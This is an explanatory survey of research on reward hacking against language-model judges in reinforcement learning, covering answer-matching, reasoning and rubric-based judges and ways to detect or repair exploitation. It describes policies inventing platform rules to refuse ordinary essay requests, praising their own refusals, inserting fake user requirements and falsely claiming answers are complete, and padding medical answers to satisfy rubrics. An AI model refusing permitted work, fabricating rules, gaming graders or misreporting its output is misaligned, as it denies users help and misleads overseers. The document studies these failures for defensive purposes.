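A judge that checks whether two answers match has to reply yes or no even when the response contains no answer. It must therefore use "no" for both wrong answers and missing ones. Ordinary tests and training data contain many wrong answers but few responses with no answer, so a judge can become good at telling whether two answers match without reliably detecting that one is missing.

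The successful repairs address this gap. The Master-RMs' extra training examples were almost all responses with no answer, and Gaia2's style check evaluates the agent's message separately from the comparison. An instruction within the comparison prompt is weaker. Qwen2.5-72B accepted opening phrases even though its prompt included an instruction to reject incomplete solutions.

For some tasks, a few lines of code could check that a response contains an answer before the judge is called. If the reference is a number, for example, the code could reject any response that doesn't contain one. This would have blocked the opening phrases and single symbols on such questions. A policy could still pass the check by adding an arbitrary number, but the judge would then have an answer to compare with the reference, and judges are much better at rejecting wrong answers than responses with no answer.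 The code-like messages in Gaia2 would be harder to catch this way, because the answer could be a name, a city or a whole sentence, and deciding whether a long message contains one may itself require a language model.

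## Refusals that persuade a reasoning judge

Huang and colleagues detected their policy's exploit by checking the training judge against GPT-4o. Such a check works only if the second judge doesn't share the first one's mistakes. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that learned to refuse ordinary requests. It earned high scores from its training judge, the larger model that this judge imitated, and GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark.

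### Training judges to imitate a larger model

The researchers, from Meta and Yale, wanted to know whether a judge that reasons before giving a score is a better source of reward. They studied open-ended requests, such as essays and advice, which have no correct answer to compare with. Following an earlier synthetic design, they let a strong model stand in for human preferences. They chose gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model from OpenAI with downloadable weights, as the reference judge. The experiment had four steps:

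1. gpt-oss-120b scored about 164,000 answers to users' requests from 0 to 9.
2. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict these scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first.
3. The researchers used the judges' scores to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.
4. At intervals, the training judge and gpt-oss-120b both scored each policy's answers to 1,000 new requests.

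The reasoning judges learned in two stages. The first, distillation, taught them to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. In the second, GRPO rewarded them for accuracy:

reward = 1 − (predicted score − reference score)² / 81

A prediction that was off by 3 earned 1 − 9/81, or 0.89, and an invalid one earned −1. This stage mainly taught the judges to finish their reasoning and give a score in the right format.

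After training, the judges agreed closely with the reference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning improved from 42 to 88, and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 86. Going by these figures, the larger judge should have been a slightly better source of reward.

### Larger judges delayed the exploitation

Every policy trained on a judge without reasoning exploited that judge. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger training judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores generally peaked higher and fell later, but they fell even with the largest. The researchers also tried a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, at four weights from 0.001 to 0.1, but the policy exploited the judge at every weight.

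Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested the effect of judge size on arithmetic word problems, where the true answers are known. The judges gave yes-or-no verdicts without seeing the correct answer or writing any reasoning. To measure how deeply a policy had fooled its judge, Wang compared the judge's false-positive rate (FPR) with its starting value:

fooled fraction = (FPR − starting FPR) / (1 − starting FPR)

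If a judge accepted 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later, the fooled fraction would be 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The table shows results for a policy with half a billion parameters that started at 33% accuracy.

| Judge | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.83 | 11% |
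| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.99 | 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.85 | 21% |

Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less. But size was a poor predictor across families, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo did worse than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen. Most wrong answers that the judges accepted were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, a larger policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

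Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, likewise found that a Gemini policy exploited a weaker judge sooner than a stronger one. A larger judge therefore delays exploitation, but by how much depends on the model family and on how long training continues.

### High scores for refusing to write an essay

The policies trained on reasoning judges with 4 or 8 billion parameters seemed to avoid the problem. They too ended with nearly the maximum score from their training judges, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b also rose, slowly until around 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gpt-oss-120b scores eventually fell, though less severely than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

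Liu and colleagues then read over 100 of the Llama policy's answers and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. When one user requested at least 350 words on habits to change in order to become successful, it refused, saying that the platform did not allow it to write text. It then invented a rule that specifically forbade this request and added an assessment praising the refusal as correct and helpful. It made some of this text look as though it came from outside the answer. The policy used this strategy consistently in the answers they read.

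The sharp rise in scores probably began when the policy discovered this strategy. A refusal can be the right response to a request that breaks a real rule, so inventing a rule gave the judge a false reason to approve of the refusal. In the example above, gpt-oss-120b treated the invented rule as genuine in its reasoning, found nothing adversarial in the answer, and gave it a 9.

The judge had enough information to avoid this mistake but misinterpreted it. Its prompt contained the user's request and no rule against essays. Markers showed where the policy's answer began and ended, and the judge had instructions to treat everything between them as the answer. The invented rule appeared only between the markers.

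OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) may offer a partial explanation. It warns that the models' written reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect OpenAI's safety policies. A model that sometimes makes up policy language might be more likely to accept a made-up policy in an answer. But Liu and colleagues didn't test this, and it would not explain why the refusals also succeeded with GPT-4.1.

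### Warnings in the judge's prompt

Trial runs had produced answers designed to manipulate the judge, so from the start the researchers had included an instruction in the judge's prompt to check for such answers and treat them as very poor.

After finding the false refusals, the researchers changed the format, wording and structure of the prompt, and added rules against this pattern. They also put rules in the system message, which gpt-oss-120b is trained to prioritize over text in an answer. The model still failed to detect the strategy. The researchers give no success rates for the different prompts, so some may have helped a little.

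These attempts changed the reference judge's prompt after the policy had finished training. Even a prompt that worked might have stopped working under further training, since Li and colleagues found new strings that fooled their repaired judges.

### The same policy on a public benchmark

The Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model on 250 creative writing requests and 500 "hard prompts", which include software and mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge, so both the judge and the task of choosing between two answers were new to the policy.

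The table shows benchmark scores, adjusted statistically for style, for two Llama policies. The first is the policy that refused requests. The second trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, and each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its GRPO group that it beat. Training this way took about six times as long as training with individually scored answers.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
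|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama policy, pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama policy, scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

By these scores, an 8-billion-parameter model was nearly as good as o3, then one of the strongest models available. Without the style adjustment, the pairwise policy scored 99.2% and 97.2%, ahead of every other model. The policy that refused requests did much worse on the hard prompts. A judge may recognize a false refusal more easily when comparing it with a competent answer to a technical question, though the paper does not investigate the difference.

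The pairwise policy had a more flexible strategy. In the researchers' example, a user asked for a Python script to take screenshots from a video every ten seconds. The policy wrote a script, then added a false version of the request with detailed formatting requirements that its own answer met. It also claimed that its answer was complete and correct. GPT-4.1 treated the false requirements as the user's and marked down the other model's answer for not meeting them.

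For hard prompts, the benchmark instructs the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two it was given. GPT-4.1 did so, but it could already see both. Its own answer followed the false requirements and reproduced the policy's script. The script would not have run, because it calls a screenshot function that does not exist in MoviePy, the video library it uses.

The benchmark results have two limits. First, the policies trained from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard, and the researchers suspect this was due to the different starting models. Second, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so the results don't show whether the strategies would persuade a judge from another company. The benchmark also offers Gemini 2.5 as a judge, but the researchers chose GPT-4.1 because its versions are easier to track.

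### Why the reference judge shared the mistake

To find out why the reasoning judges led to such high reference scores, Liu and colleagues changed one part of the judges' training at a time.

| Training judge | Agreement with reference judge | Policies' reference scores by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Low |
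| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | High |

gpt-oss-120b wrote the rubrics, one for each request. They gave the 14-billion-parameter judge the highest agreement in the table, but policies still exploited it. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges with and without distillation differed by less than one point in agreement, yet only distillation led to high reference scores. An untrained Qwen3-4B reasoning judge produced very little improvement.

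Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the reference's reasoning to be effective. The refusals allow a less favorable explanation. A judge that learns to reason like gpt-oss-120b may also learn its mistakes, so a policy that exploits the judge is likely to exploit gpt-oss-120b too. This explanation fits the distillation results, but it can't be complete, since the training judge did not learn from GPT-4.1's reasoning.

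The researchers also varied how much the 8-billion-parameter judge reasoned. They trained it on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning at low, medium and high effort, which led to averages of 43, 200 and 982 tokens per verdict. Policies trained with the low-effort judge exploited it more severely, those trained with the medium-effort judge got better reference scores, and those trained with the high-effort judge got the best results on average.

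More reasoning clearly made it harder to get a high score from the training judge without also getting one from the reference judge. Whether it led to more useful answers is unknown, because the Llama policy had raised the reference judge's score by refusing to help, and both judges are models that could make the same mistake.

### Checking one judge with another

The reference judge's scores did reveal that policies were exploiting the judges that did not reason. But when its scores rise along with the training reward, the policy may have improved, or it may have found a mistake that both judges make. A shared mistake is more likely if the judges are similar, and in this experiment one had trained on the other's reasoning.

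Exploits vary in how often they transfer to other judges. Wang showed Llama 3.2 3B wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers that policies had learned to give against the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama, with fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18. Answers learned against the two larger Qwen judges partly fooled it, with fractions from 0.07 to 0.36. Training against a better judge may thus leave the policy exploiting mistakes that more models share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in models' ordinary mistakes, which overlapped more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

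Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found stronger transfer. A Qwen3-4B model had to answer arithmetic problems without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. It then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones and was trained to prefer those it had accepted. Training raised the share of answers it accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou then gave the wrong answers to other judges.

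| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

Requiring all three families to agree helped, but more than half of the wrong answers still passed. Zhou then trained policies with unanimous acceptance as the reward. The share of wrong answers accepted by Qwen3-14B, a judge not used in the training, rose from 56% to 85%. A policy that has to satisfy several judges learns to exploit the mistakes they share, and other judges are likely to make those mistakes too.

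Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much models' errors overlap even when no policy is trying to fool them. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of c, the number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

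k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that averaging the scores of several judges can reduce errors peculiar to one judge but not errors that all of them make. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average judgment of four models from different families. Accuracy on arithmetic problems improved at first and then declined, while the average reward kept rising.

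Evidence that doesn't come from another judge's overall score is therefore valuable. Liu and colleagues discovered the refusals just by reading answers. Counting how often the policy refused harmless requests would probably have revealed them too, just as checking the NetHack agent's average depth could have exposed its hallucinated Oracle.

### Giving the judge independent information

Zhou's most effective fix was to make the judge solve the problem and write down its own final answer before evaluating the policy's. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had finished worked about equally well. When the judge was only told to recompute the solution, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers.

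This repair depends on whether the judge can solve the problem. Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of these problems when allowed to reason. On programming tasks, writing a solution first helped the larger judges, but it made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge easier to fool because most of its solutions were wrong.

GPT-4.1 also wrote its own answer before judging the screenshot script, but by then the policy's text had changed how it interpreted the request. Hiding both candidate answers until it had written its own would have kept the false requirements out of that answer, though GPT-4.1 could still have accepted them during the comparison.

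Kenton and colleagues instead gave the judge an opponent's argument. One copy of the policy solved a mathematics problem, and another, the critic, argued that the solution was wrong. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. If six votes favored the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

Without a critic, the policy's reward rose while its accuracy fell, and the judge got worse at recognizing correct answers. Adding a critic kept the judge's performance stable for much longer and the policy's accuracy near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a policy rewarded using the correct answers. In early experiments, the critic also exploited the judge, winning almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words.

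A critic might have pointed out that no rule prevented the Llama policy from writing an essay. But researchers tested both repairs mainly on problems with definite answers, where they could count the judge's mistakes. Zhou's method also accepts an answer only if it matches the judge's own, and two good essays on the same subject would almost never match.

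## Medical and scientific answers written to satisfy a rubric

Good answers to a medical question can differ widely, so a judge can't grade them by matching them to a reference answer. Instead, people or a language model write a rubric for each question, and the judge checks the answer against each criterion, such as whether it advises the user to see a doctor. People can inspect the judge's mark for each criterion, which they can't do with a single score for overall quality. Policies have still learned to exploit both the judges' marks and the rubrics.

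### From criteria to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early paper on the method, used four kinds of criteria: essential facts or safety checks, important reasoning, optional extras, and pitfalls, which are common mistakes. A criterion that describes a mistake can have a negative weight. In the formula that Mahmoud and colleagues use, an answer earns this weight by avoiding the mistake:

reward = (weight of good features present + weight of mistakes avoided) / total weight

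The formula ignores the minus signs when adding up the weights. Suppose a user describes sudden chest pain and the rubric has three criteria.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services | 5 |
| Lists at least three warning signs of a heart attack | 3 |
| Suggests waiting to see if the pain passes | −2 |

An answer that tells the user to call, lists two warning signs and doesn't suggest waiting earns (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. If the judge wrongly accepts the two signs as three, the answer earns 1.

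This mistake also affects the other answers in a GRPO group. Suppose three answers earn 0.7 each. A fourth lists three warning signs but only remarks that heart attacks are emergencies, so it should earn (0 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5. The average is 0.65, and training makes the fourth answer less likely. But if the judge treats the remark as advice to call for help, the fourth answer earns 1 and the average rises to 0.775. Training now makes the fourth answer more likely and the three better ones less likely. Fan and Yoon (2026) point out in *MetaRubric* that one undeserved credit can reverse an update in this way.

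### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train copies of Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions. In each field, one copy had GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, as its judge, and the other had gpt-oss-120b, which accepted invented refusals in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. The reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

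Before training, the researchers compared the verdicts of several possible judges with the panel's majority verdicts on the starting policy's answers. "Undeserved credits" are the share of all verdicts in which the judge marked a criterion as met but the panel disagreed.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Undeserved credits, medicine | Agreement, science | Undeserved credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
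| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

They also compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using a measure from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing met and unmet criteria. GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. Gpt-oss-120b scored about 80, about the same as the panel's members, which scored between 79 and 81. The panel's main advantage is that it combines the verdicts of models from three different companies.

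### The exploitation rate

During training, a policy starts to get credit for criteria it used to miss. To find out how much of this credit was undeserved, the researchers tested each policy on 300 new questions every 25 steps. A criterion counted as newly credited if the training judge marked it as met but had not done so 25 steps earlier. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

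If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 50 and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 20, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the new credit was undeserved by the end. These figures are probably too low, since a credit counts as undeserved only if all three panel models reject it. But the undeserved share can also rise because real improvements become rarer, even if the number of undeserved credits stays the same, so it is best read alongside the panel's own scores. In medicine, the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising.

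HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, gave a similar result. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that score.

Larger policies were no less prone to exploit the weak judge. When the researchers repeated the medical experiment with 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, these policies earned more reward from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The researchers trained only one policy in each setting, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

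### How judges misread criteria

Across the four main runs, the judges gave 53,447 undeserved credits. GPT-5.4 described the cause of each in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three main types. The examples in the table are invented.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion requires a drug's dose and its main side effect, but the answer gives only the dose. |
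| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires advice to see a doctor, but the answer says only that the condition can be serious. |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion requires an explanation of how a drug lowers blood pressure, but the answer discusses blood pressure in general. |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The most common type of error violated an explicit instruction in the judges' prompt to mark a criterion as met only if the answer satisfied every part of it.

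The policies trained on medical and scientific questions gained from many small instances of lenient grading. Their answers came close enough to the criteria to get credit, so the exploitation is harder to notice when reading them than it was with the policies that stopped after an opening phrase, a single trick that worked on almost every question.

Fan and Yoon tested whether an answer must contain the required content to get credit. In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a heart procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric required the policy to ask where the patient lived. The policy only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

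The test used 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion. GPT-5.5 made two versions of each answer, one with everything that satisfied the criterion deleted and only the general remarks left, and another with the general remarks deleted and the required content kept. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit.

| Judge | Required content deleted | General remarks deleted |
|---|---|---|
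| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, removing required content reduced credit by only 11 percentage points more than removing remarks that should not have mattered. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B with either judge, its training reward rose while its scores from a panel of three stronger models fell.

The proposed fix, MetaRubric, has the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. A small model also tries to answer multiple-choice questions using only the policy's answer, and the policy earns extra reward if the model finds the right facts there. On PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, policies trained this way were 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than those trained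 with an ordinary rubric judge. MetaRubric also changes the wording and weights of the criteria during training, so the stricter scoring may account for only part of the gain.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Even an accurate judge can reward a bad answer if the rubric is incomplete. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b with the original model's answers on 500 questions. The panel's models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

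The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

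Longer answers contained more false claims. However, among answers to the same question, those that met more of the criteria about what to include did not tend to have a higher share of false claims. The policy seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

The size of the reversal depends partly on the judges' instructions. The researchers told the judges without the rubric to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Judges with different instructions might have penalized the extra length less. On HealthBench questions, where the policy's answers grew less, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

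Using a better training judge reduced the drop in the overall rating. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rating fell more than twice as far in medicine and about five times as far in science as it did with the better judge.

### Missing criteria or a bad sum?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead attributes the same reversal to the weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones.

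The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured the coverage and appropriateness of its answers. Coverage was its HealthBench score under each question's own criteria. Appropriateness was its score on separate criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, that covered whether the answer made the right decision for the user, for example by stating clearly that the user needed emergency care. With a weighted sum as the reward, training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

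The incentive was visible before training, when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

They then trained policies with other ways of combining the criteria. In ProRubric, their own method, a language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit.

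| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the weighted sum was part of the problem. Length alone does not explain the loss, because making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of it.

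Adding up scores can't fully explain the remaining loss in appropriateness, which the researchers attribute to ProRubric still summing the scores of its groups. Appropriateness was no higher with a single group, where there is nothing to add. Some of the loss probably comes from what the criteria reward and leave out, as Mahmoud and colleagues argued. The untrained model also sets a high baseline, because its cautious answers did well on appropriateness while missing most of the rubric's requirements.

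The problem's severity varied by field. Under a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers could not explain why it rose in writing.

### Deciding when to stop

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. Their measure, the self-internalization gap, uses only the policy's own probabilities:

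1. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have the policy write ten answers to each of 300 questions.
2. They calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to these answers while it can read the rubric.
3. They repeat the calculation for the same answers with the rubric removed.
4. They subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3.

If the average is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, the kind of answer it would write if it could see it. This target is hard to reach. In medicine, even the untrained model earned a reward of 0.75 from the panel when its instructions included the rubric, while the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini never earned more than 0.38 without it.

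In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, then stalled or widened. The judge's own reward kept rising until the end or almost the end, so it did not indicate when to stop training.

Stopping at the right time made only a small difference in these runs. Across the three policy sizes, the medical policy chosen by its gap scored at most 0.13 points below the best choice in panel reward, on a 100-point scale. The policy chosen by the training judge's reward scored 0.45 to 1.81 points below the best choice.

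The gap also can't reveal a flaw in the rubric, because it measures progress toward answers written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, but the final policy lost to the original model when the panel judged without the rubric.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at each training step, instead of stopping training early. They used the same selection for every answer in a GRPO group so that the rewards stayed comparable. As a result, a stock phrase that satisfies one generic criterion, such as "well organized", earns a reward only some of the time.

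In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided the reference scores. On science questions, the reference score peaked at 67.5 with the full rubric and averaged 50.4 late in training. When about half the criteria were ignored, it peaked at 69.8 and averaged 57.4 late in training. In medicine, the late average improved by only 2 points. The policies still got worse after their peak, but less severely. Ignoring similar criteria together helped further, because otherwise a near-duplicate of an ignored criterion could keep rewarding the same exploit.

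### Answers that praise themselves

A policy can also raise its score by praising its own answer, as the Llama policy did when it added a favorable assessment of its refusal. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) report a milder form of this in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B using more than 10,000 rubrics. In early runs, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, so they looked for recurring patterns in answers with unusually high rewards. Their fix targeted the habits of opening with a compliment on the user's question and describing the answer itself as, for example, comprehensive or well structured.

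In later training, a separate check looked for both habits and gave a reward of zero to any answer that contained either. The researchers report that this prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed them to train for longer. They give no figures for how common self-praise was or how much the check reduced it. The check relies on typical words and sentence patterns, so a policy might learn forms of self-praise that the check misses.

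### Planting a bias in the judge

With an ordinary judge, it is hard to tell when exploitation began or which of the judge's preferences caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias to the reward. Their system, CHERRL, calculates

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

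The bonus was 1 if a second judge found a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a warm tone with blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus for one feature at a time, on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges.

They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers. That step depends on the thresholds, so they tried 12 combinations and used the step that came up most often.

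| Planted bias | Task | Start of exploitation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | HealthBench | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Fixed format | VerInstruct | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | Step 478 | 0.53 |
| Warm tone | VerInstruct | Not found | – |
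| Fixed format | HealthBench | Not found | – |

The odds ratio measures how the feature was associated with quality during the first 60 steps. If 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones had the feature, the ratio would be (0.2/0.8) / (0.1/0.9) = 2.25. A ratio below 1 means that the feature was more common in poor answers. Self-praise had the lowest ratios, and the policy took longest to find it, probably because the ordinary judge's scores initially discouraged answers that contained it. The trend is clear but comes from only six runs. The researchers suspect that the policy missed the other two biases because it rarely produced those features on those tasks.

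Once the policy found a bias, it usually exploited it much more within 100 steps. The fixed format spread more slowly. When the researchers asked the untrained policy to use this format, it succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger bonus made the policy find a bias sooner but did not make the format spread faster.

The self-praise bias took the longest to find but lowered the policy's HealthBench score the most. The untrained model scored 42.8. Training raised the score to 47.4 without a planted bias and lowered it to 36.1 with the self-praise bias. With the word and tone biases, the score ended slightly above 42.8.

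### Finding the start of exploitation in training logs

The start of exploitation is known in CHERRL, so Wang and colleagues could also test ways of detecting it. They built a language-model agent that reads the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards from a training run, but not the separate bonus. The agent compares early and late answers, guesses what the policy is exploiting, counts how often this appears at different steps, then searches more closely around the point where it becomes common.

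| Detector | Total error over six runs, in steps | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor with Qwen3.5-plus | 217 over the three runs it detected | 3 |

Claude Code is a general-purpose coding agent. The fixed monitor checked a few answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps without comparing them across time. The detection agent had an average error of 20 steps and cost about five cents per run. Most of its total error came from the fixed format on VerInstruct, where exploitation grew so gradually that its start was hard to define.

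All six runs contained exploitation, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The planted features also left obvious traces, such as a repeated phrase or a closing compliment. An answer that gives two warning signs instead of three leaves no such trace, so an agent would have to check it against the rubric to notice that the credit was undeserved.

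## Predicting which flaw a policy will find

The detection agent built by Wang and colleagues finds exploitation in a run's logs after it has happened. A warning before training would save compute, but testing the judge alone doesn't provide one, because a judge may accept a dozen kinds of empty answer and a policy usually exploits only one or two. Lyu and colleagues found that they could often predict which ones by taking one measurement of the judge and one of the policy.

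### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues call the share of the policy's answers that follow a pattern its propensity. Because training reinforces only patterns that the policy produces and the judge accepts, they multiply propensity by the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern:

exposure = answers per training step × propensity × false-positive rate

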